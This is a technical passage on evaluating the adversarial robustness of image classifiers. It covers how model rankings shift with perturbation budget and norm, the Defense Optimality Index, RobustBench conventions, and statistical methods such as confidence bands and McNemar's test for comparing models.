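With an ℓ2 budget, the curves no longer cross, and the averaging classifier is ahead at every budget. The most efficient way for an attack of ℓ2 length ε to lower the average is to move each of the 100 weak features by ε/10, which moves the average by only ε/10. At ε = 0.9, the averaging classifier is still right 98.2% of the time, while the single-feature classifier stays at 90% until ε = 1 and then falls to zero. The change of norm stretches the averaging classifier's curve by a factor of ten and leaves the single-feature classifier's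 curve unchanged. Risse and colleagues give an example of two linear classifiers whose curves cross under ℓ2 but not under ℓ∞.

Curves can also cross more than once. Risse's team proved that for any two finite lists of budgets with no value in common, there are data and two classifiers such that one classifier is better at every budget on the first list and the other is better at every budget on the second. They place groups of points so that the classifiers lose accuracy alternately as ε grows. The first loss is one unit of accuracy and every later loss is two, so the classifier that lost accuracy most recently is always behind. Both classifiers have perfect accuracy at ε = 0, so curves can cross even when clean accuracy is equal.

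### Crossings between trained networks

The proof uses artificial data, but Risse and colleagues also found crossings between real networks. They used the full CIFAR-10 test set to compare small networks that had the same architecture but were each trained by a different method. The table shows adversarial accuracy, converted from their error rates. Margin regularisation pushes decision boundaries away from the training images during training.

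| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Margin regularisation with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Training with a provable bound on the loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin regularisation for all norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255. Papers on CIFAR-10 use all three budgets, so a researcher could truthfully report any of these results. Between 1/255 and 8/255, adversarial training loses 54 points and the provable method loses only 30, so adversarial training goes from leading the provable method by five points to trailing it by 19. These models are weak by today's standards, and the team attacked them only with PGD, so the exact figures matter less than the size of the reversals.

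Dong and colleagues found that the accuracy curves of two stronger models cross. Under white-box attacks, TRADES had higher accuracy than a model trained by Mądry's method at ε = 0.05 (about 13 levels) but lower accuracy at 0.15 (about 38 levels). The curves therefore cross above the reference budget of 8 levels. At 38 levels, no classifier can classify every CIFAR-10 image correctly, so higher accuracy there matters little.

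Dong's team also found that the ranking of two models can depend on the number of attack steps. The evaluator therefore has to use equally strong attacks for both curves. Otherwise the curves may cross only because one attack needed more steps to converge.

### The 2026 rank changes

Scionis and colleagues ran the most extensive recent test of how model rankings depend on ε. They ranked 20 CIFAR-10 and 10 ImageNet models, most of them adversarially trained, by accuracy under AutoAttack at ten budgets, using 1,000 images for each model and norm. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved at least five places in the ranking across the range of budgets. Under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten moved at least two places.

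Rankings at a single ε may be less arbitrary than these numbers make them look, because a rank doesn't show the size of the gap between models. The top three ImageNet models were within nine images of each other at the reference budget, so a few images could reorder them. Near the ends of the range, where the models' accuracies bunch together, small differences can move a model several places. The next section explains how to tell whether such gaps are larger than chance would produce.

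The ℓ2 result also mixes models trained for different purposes. Only five of the 20 CIFAR-10 models were trained with ℓ2 perturbations, and 12 were trained with only ℓ∞ ones. One model trained for ℓ1 ranked 14th under ℓ2 at the reference budget of 0.5, with 62.2% accuracy, but third by the area under its curve. This change in rank matters to someone choosing an ℓ2 defence, but it does not show that a ranking of models trained for ℓ2 would be equally unstable.

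Scionis and colleagues report only one pair of models, both for ImageNet, whose order reversed beyond the ℓ∞ reference budget. Rodriguez-Munoz's model led Chen's by 8.7 points at 4/255 but fell behind at larger budgets. If this is the only such pair, most of the ℓ∞ changes in ranking on ImageNet happened below the reference budget, where clean accuracy still has a large influence.

Their other results suggest that more curves cross. On CIFAR-10, Gowal's best model had 66.5% accuracy at 8/255 and Cui's had 67.8%, but the area under Gowal's curve was larger. Gowal's model must therefore be more accurate at some other budget. RobustBench lists what are probably the same two models, and Cui's is also more accurate there on clean images, so the curves most likely cross beyond 8/255.

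The choice of ε made little difference to the ℓ∞ ranking on CIFAR-10. Ranking the 20 models by area under the accuracy curve instead of by accuracy at 8/255 moved none of them more than two places. Changing the norm had a much larger effect. Gowal's model ranked first by area for ℓ∞ perturbations, but 16th for ℓ2 and 14th for ℓ1. An evaluator with limited computing time may learn more from testing a second norm than from testing more closely spaced values of ε.

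### The Defense Optimality Index

To rank models without choosing an ε, Scionis and colleagues propose the Defense Optimality Index. The calculation has three steps:

1. Attack every model and record the smallest successful perturbation found for each image.
2. For each image, keep the largest of these distances over all the models. The curve of these distances, which the team calls the defence frontier, belongs to an imaginary model that does as well on each image as the best real one.
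3. Divide the area under a model's own curve by the area under the frontier.

The area under a curve equals the mean distance, so the index is a ratio of two means. The following invented example has two models and four images, with distances in levels.

| Image | Model P | Model Q | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 20 | 20 |
| Mean | 5 | 6 | 8 |
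| Index | 62.5% | 75% | 100% |

Q has the higher index, although P is more accurate at every budget below 6 levels. At ε = 3, P classifies three of the four images correctly and Q classifies one. Q's lead comes entirely from image 4. If the evaluator computes both areas only up to 8 levels, P's area is 5 and Q's is 3, so P ranks higher.

Ranking models by the area under the accuracy curve treats every budget up to the end of the range as equally likely, including budgets so large that the true label is in doubt. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the area does not show whether a model is more robust to small perturbations or to large ones, and they advise evaluators to consider which part of the curve matters for their purpose. In their ℓ2 results, a CIFAR-10 model by Wang was more accurate than one by Maini at the reference budget, 71.1% to 58.9%, but Maini's had a slightly higher area-based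 index, 60.4% to 59.5%.

The index also depends on the pool of models. Suppose a third model joins P and Q, with distances of 10, 2, 2 and 2. The frontier's distance for image 1 rises from 2 to 10 and its mean distance rises from 8 to 10, so P's index falls to 50% and Q's to 60%, although neither model has changed. Their order stays the same because both areas are divided by the same number. Indices from different pools are therefore not comparable, and neither are indices under different norms. The team has released its pool so that other researchers can measure new models against the same frontier.

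A failed attack on one model can distort the results for the whole pool. If a model masks its gradients, the attack finds distances that are too large, which raises the frontier and that model's index and lowers every other model's index. This is a real risk because the team's attacks all rely on gradients. However, the indices were stable for the models they tested. Tripling the computation from 4,000 to 12,000 queries per image changed no index by more than about four percentage points, and the models' ranking stayed the same in six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset.

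Comparing whole curves can also save computation when testing whether a new model beats an established one. Scionis and colleagues suggest attacking the new model with the 4,000-query set first, then comparing its curve with the established model's curve from the 12,000-query set. If the new model's curve is lower throughout, the evaluator can reject it, because more attacks could only lower it. In their example, this ruled out Maini's model in favor of Gowal's under ℓ∞ with a third of the queries. However, the established model's curve is also only an upper bound, so the rejection assumes that no stronger attack would lower it.

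### One agreed budget or a whole curve

Dong et al. and Risse et al. both recommend curves as the standard way to compare models, because when two models' curves cross, a researcher can make either model look better by choosing ε.

The arguments for one agreed budget are mostly practical. One is that, as Risse and colleagues concede, approximating curves for the best classifiers on large datasets takes a great deal of computation, because the evaluator needs strong attacks that find nearly minimal perturbations. Minimum-norm attacks have since reduced the computation needed, though not for every unusual defence.

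A fixed budget also makes models easier to compare. Croce and colleagues run AutoAttack themselves on every model submitted to RobustBench, so the results don't depend on each designer's choice of attack. A new model evaluated at ε = 8/255 can be compared immediately with dozens of others going back to 2018. If everyone agrees on the budget beforehand, researchers also can't choose the most flattering ε after seeing the results.

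A benchmark with one budget also has a precise threat model. Croce's team ranks models under the perturbations they were trained to resist and criticises an earlier benchmark for not doing so. A model trained at 8/255 is not meant to resist perturbations of 32/255, so its designers could reasonably object to a ranking that gives the two budgets equal weight. The ℓ2 results above show how much a ranking can change when it includes models trained for other norms.

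To keep its comparisons reliable, RobustBench normally excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, use randomness, or run an optimisation loop for each image. Croce and colleagues say that these designs usually make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. Anyone evaluating an excluded model therefore can't place it in RobustBench's ranking and needs attacks adapted to that model.

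These arguments justify keeping a reference budget but not measuring only there. A curve that includes the reference budget gives the benchmark's number and shows whether the ranking holds at nearby budgets. If one model leads from 4/255 to 12/255, a crossing at 40/255 hardly matters. But if the order reverses between 6/255 and 10/255, the ranking depends on the convention of testing at 8/255, and researchers should report that.

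### Choosing a measure for the decision

The formula for a share q of attacked images extends to several budgets. If an evaluator expects no attack on 90% of images, an attack at 4/255 on 8% and one at 8/255 on 2%, the expected accuracy is 0.90 times the clean accuracy, plus 0.08 times the accuracy at 4/255 and 0.02 times the accuracy at 8/255. With weights like these, the robust model with the higher clean accuracy will usually have the higher expected accuracy. Evaluators rarely know these shares in advance, so it helps to try several sets of weights and see whether the preferred model changes.

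White-box accuracy can help to rank models even when the likely attackers know little about them, although it greatly understates the models' accuracy against such attackers. Djilani and colleagues found that ImageNet defences built to withstand AutoAttack also resisted black-box attacks well. One strong transfer attack succeeded 87.39% of the time on a standard model but only 2.17% of the time on an adversarially trained model from 2020.

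The table matches common decisions with the measures that suit them.

| Decision | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Choosing a model to deploy when attacks are occasional | Expected accuracy, with weights for no attack and for each likely budget |
| Choosing a model when an attacker may target any image | Adversarial accuracy at the largest budget the attacker could use |
| Testing whether a training method protects right answers | Success rate, reported with clean accuracy, on the same architecture and training data |
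| Placing a new defence among published ones | Adversarial accuracy at the reference budget |
| Choosing between models when the budget is unknown | Both full curves or, if they cross, the area up to a stated limit |
| Choosing a model when the attacker may use several norms | A separate curve for each norm, and the share of images that withstand all of them |

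## Sampling error in the counts and the curve

A test set is a sample of the images a classifier could be given, and another sample would give somewhat different counts. A different 1,000 images could easily change the order of the three best ImageNet models that Scionis and colleagues tested, whose counts were only nine images apart.

### How many images evaluators attack

Evaluators use small samples because strong attacks are slow. Croce and colleagues found that AutoAttack took 11.8 hours on a single V100 GPU to run on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images against a model with 62.82% adversarial accuracy. They considered ImageNet's 50,000 validation images too many for slow attacks, so RobustBench uses 5,000 of them. They drew these at random once and published the image IDs so that everyone can attack the same images. Attacking a small ResNet-18 took 1.6 hours on this subset and would have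 taken about 16 on the full set.

The largest set of attacks that Scionis and colleagues used makes 12 million queries for each model and norm, even with only 1,000 images per dataset. Certification by randomised smoothing takes even more computation. *SoK* (2020), a comparison of certification methods, classifies 101,000 noisy copies of each image and uses only 500 test images, following what was then common practice. Risse and colleagues were able to use full test sets, but their networks had only four layers of weights.

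### The interval at one budget

Suppose an evaluator draws n images at random and a share p of them withstand the attack. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the accuracy under that attack, over all images of the same kind, is

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n).

If many evaluators each drew their own sample, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true value. The table gives each interval's half-width in percentage points.

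| Images | Accuracy near 50% | Near 70% | Near 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | ±4.4 | ±4.0 | ±2.6 |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 | ±2.8 | ±1.9 |
| 5,000 | ±1.4 | ±1.3 | ±0.8 |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 | ±0.9 | ±0.6 |

Halving the width takes four times as many images.

The formula is unreliable when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. One of the CIFAR-10 models that Scionis's team tested got none of the 1,000 images right at the reference budget, which gives an interval of ±0 under the formula. But a model with a true accuracy of 0.3% would also score zero on about one sample in 20, so the result only shows that the accuracy is probably below 0.3%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, gives reasonable intervals at both extremes.

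These intervals are for accuracy on new images, which is usually what people want to know. Even CIFAR-10's full 10,000 test images leave an uncertainty of about a point in that accuracy. Someone who only wants to know the accuracy on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images can multiply the half-width for a random 5,000 by √(1 − 5,000/50,000), which reduces it from 1.4 points to 1.3. Attacking all 50,000 would leave no sampling error in that figure.

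The attack success rate has a wider interval than adversarial accuracy at the same percentage, because its denominator includes only the images the model classified correctly before the attack. The difference is small for accurate models. In the invented case with 300 flipped images out of 900, the success rate is 33.3% ± 3.1 points, and a denominator of 1,000 would give ±2.9. The difference is larger for RobustBench's five-layer network, which has a clean accuracy of 44.73%. It would classify only about 447 of 1,000 sampled images correctly, so its success rate of 27% would have an interval of ±4.1 points, compared with ±2.9 for its adversarial accuracy.

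### A band for the whole curve

An evaluator normally attacks the same images at every ε, so the sampling errors along a curve are correlated. If the sample happens to contain too many easily fooled images, the curve will probably be too low over a wide range of ε.

Suppose accuracy is 60% at ε = 4 and 50% at ε = 6, and every image that withstands the larger budget also withstands the smaller. The correlation between the two measured accuracies is then √(p₂(1 − p₁)/(p₁(1 − p₂))), where p₁ is 0.6 and p₂ is 0.5, or about 0.82. Because of this correlation, the drop in accuracy has a smaller margin of error than either accuracy. The drop equals the share of images whose smallest successful perturbation is above 4 and at most 6, which is 10% ± 1.9 points with 1,000 images. Treating the two accuracies as independent would give ± 4.3 points.

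Drawing a separate 95% interval at each point doesn't give a 95% band for the curve, because each interval has its own chance of missing. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality deals with all the points together. It applies because the curve is one minus the distribution function of the images' distances, where the distribution function at ε is the share of images with a distance of ε or less. For n independent images, the inequality is

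P(largest gap between the measured and true curves > t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives t = √(ln 40/(2n)), so the band is ±4.3 points with 1,000 images, ±1.9 with 5,000 and ±1.4 with 10,000. *Center Smoothing* (2021) uses the one-sided version, with half-width √(ln(1/α)/(2m)) for m samples, to bound how far a network's output moves under random noise. Applying that version on each side with α = 0.025 gives the same band.

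The band holds at every ε simultaneously, so an evaluator can pick a budget after seeing the curve and still trust the interval there. The band also gives an interval for the median distance, which with 1,000 images runs from the budget where the measured curve passes 54.3% to the budget where it passes 45.7%. For the ten-image example from earlier sections, the band is ±43 points, so an evaluator could infer almost nothing about other images from that curve.

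The band has the same width everywhere, so it is wider than necessary near 0% and 100%, where accuracy varies less between samples. With a fixed grid of 12 budgets, the evaluator can widen the ordinary intervals by replacing 1.96 with 2.87, which keeps the chance that any of them misses the true accuracy at about 5% or less. With 1,000 images this gives ±4.5 points near 50%, slightly wider than the band, but ±2.7 near 90%. The band also needs one distance per image, from a minimum-norm attack or from carrying successes forward, because a raw curve that rises with ε is not one minus a distribution function.

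The area under the full curve is the mean distance, so its standard error is the standard deviation of the distances divided by √n. *PROVEN* (2018) contains a check of this rule, using certified radii instead of attack distances. It drew random sets of MNIST images 100 times and computed the mean certified ε of each set. The standard deviation of these means was 0.00165 with 10 images, 0.00076 with 50 and 0.00054 with 100. Given the value for 10 images, the rule predicts 0.00074 for 50 and 0.00052 for 100.

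The same experiment shows how much sampling error falls when two methods are compared on the same images. It measured how much a probabilistic certificate improved on a worst-case one. With ten images, the mean radius under each method varied by about 6% from one draw to the next. The improvement averaged 44.75%, with a standard deviation of only 1.12 percentage points, because a draw that raised one mean also raised the other. With separate images for each method, the standard deviation would have been about 13 points.

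### Comparing two models image by image

Two classifiers benefit in the same way, because images that are easy to attack on one are often easy on the other. Suppose an evaluator attacks models A and B on the same 1,000 images at the same ε:

| | B correct | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A correct** | 605 | 45 |
| **A wrong** | 30 | 320 |

A has an adversarial accuracy of 65.0% and B has 63.5%. The 925 images on which they agree contribute nothing to the gap of 1.5 points. If the two models were equally accurate under attack over all images, each of the 75 disagreements would be as likely to favour A as B, like the toss of a fair coin. McNemar's test asks whether a split of 45 to 30 is too uneven for that. Without a continuity correction, its statistic is

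(45 − 30)²/(45 + 30) = 3.0,

which gives a p-value of about 0.08. A split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time between equally accurate models, so the usual 5% threshold is not met. The exact coin-toss calculation is a little more cautious, at about 0.11, and is the better choice when there are few disagreements.

The interval for the gap also depends mainly on the disagreements. If b images survive only on A and c only on B, it is

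(b − c)/n ± 1.96 · √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n,

or 1.5 ± 1.7 points. An evaluator who ignored the pairing and combined the two models' separate intervals would get ±4.2. If the true shares are 4.5% and 3%, the paired test needs about 2,600 images for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing each model on its own separate sample would take about 16,000 images per model.

The formula also works for the drop in accuracy because the before-and-after table has the same layout. In the invented case with 300 flipped and 20 newly correct images, the drop is 28 ± 3.0 points.

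Published accuracies give the difference b − c but not the number of disagreements, b + c. The difference still limits the test's possible results, because the statistic exceeds the 5% threshold of 3.84 only if b + c is less than (b − c)²/3.84. The table applies this limit to pairs of models that Scionis and colleagues attacked with AutoAttack at the ℓ∞ reference budgets.

| Models | Accuracies | Gap in images | Significant if they disagree on |
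|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Rodriguez-Munoz and Singh's best | 53.9% and 53.8% | 1 | Never |
| ImageNet, Rodriguez-Munoz and Singh's second-best | 53.9% and 53.0% | 9 | At most 21 images |
| CIFAR-10, Xu and Pang | 64.8% and 62.5% | 23 | At most 137 images |
| ImageNet, Rodriguez-Munoz and Chen | 53.9% and 45.2% | 87 | Any number |

The first pair is effectively tied. The second probably is too, since two separately trained networks are likely to disagree on more than 21 images in 1,000. Xu's lead over Pang may or may not be due to chance, and only the results for each image would settle it. The 87-image gap is larger than chance would normally produce, no matter how the errors overlap.

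A full ranking involves many such tests. Twenty models make 190 pairs, so if all 20 were equally accurate, about nine or ten pairs would pass the 5% threshold by chance. One simple correction is to divide the threshold by the number of pairs. To compare areas instead of accuracies, the evaluator can subtract one model's distance from the other's for each image and compute the standard error of the mean difference. In the earlier four-image example, model Q led model P by 1 level on average, with a standard error of 3.7.

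### Restarts, software and training runs

Most attacks start from random points, so running one twice on the same images can give slightly different counts. Croce and colleagues measured this variation by running AutoAttack with four random seeds on each of four models. The last column gives the sampling interval for comparison.

| Dataset and norm | Images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation over seeds | Sampling interval |
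|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 10,000 | 62.82% | 0.016 points | ±0.95 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 10,000 | 78.80% | 0.000 points | ±0.80 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 10,000 | 28.84% | 0.018 points | ±0.89 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 5,000 | 25.31% | 0.010 points | ±1.2 points |

A standard deviation of 0.016 percentage points is less than two images in 10,000. About ten borderline images, each with an even chance of being misclassified, would produce that much variation.

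Other attacks vary about as little. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack* (2021) reports four runs of an attack with a learned optimiser on each of four CIFAR-10 models, with a standard deviation of about 0.01 points. The attack lowered accuracy by only 0.13 to 0.15 points more than the version of PGD it extends, but that difference is over ten times the standard deviation. Wu and colleagues evaluated several models three times. For two of these models, the reported variation without a defence was at most 0.05 for any attack. It reached 0.14 when they added random noise to the images as a defence, because the classifier's predictions then varied too.

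Software versions can change measured accuracy more than the random seed does. Croce and colleagues found that using different versions of PyTorch and its image library changed a model's clean accuracy by up to 0.16 percentage points, or eight of the 5,000 ImageNet images. They suspect that small differences in preprocessing are the cause, and they fixed which versions RobustBench uses.

A stable result can still greatly overstate robust accuracy if the attack is weak, and confidence intervals don't account for that bias. On one CIFAR-10 defence, AutoAttack left 18.50% accuracy, with a sampling interval of ±0.8 points for 10,000 images. Croce and colleagues then ran its Square Attack component from 30 random starts instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.40%. The upper end of an interval for adversarial accuracy is still a valid upper limit on robust accuracy, at the stated confidence, because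 robust accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under any one attack. The lower end is a lower limit only on accuracy under the attack used.

All these repeats used already trained models. Training is random too, because the initial weights and the order of the images vary, so the same method produces a different model each time. McNemar's test compares two trained models, but a claim about two training methods needs several models from each.

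Suppose three models trained by one method have adversarial accuracies of 51.0%, 51.6% and 52.4% on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and three trained by another have 50.1%, 50.8% and 51.5%. The first method's average is 0.9 points higher, but with only three models each, the 95% interval on the difference is about ±1.6 points. A researcher who trained one model per method might have got the 52.4% and the 50.1%. That gap of 230 images would be significant under McNemar's test however the errors overlapped. The result would be correct for those two models, but the evidence on the two methods is inconclusive.
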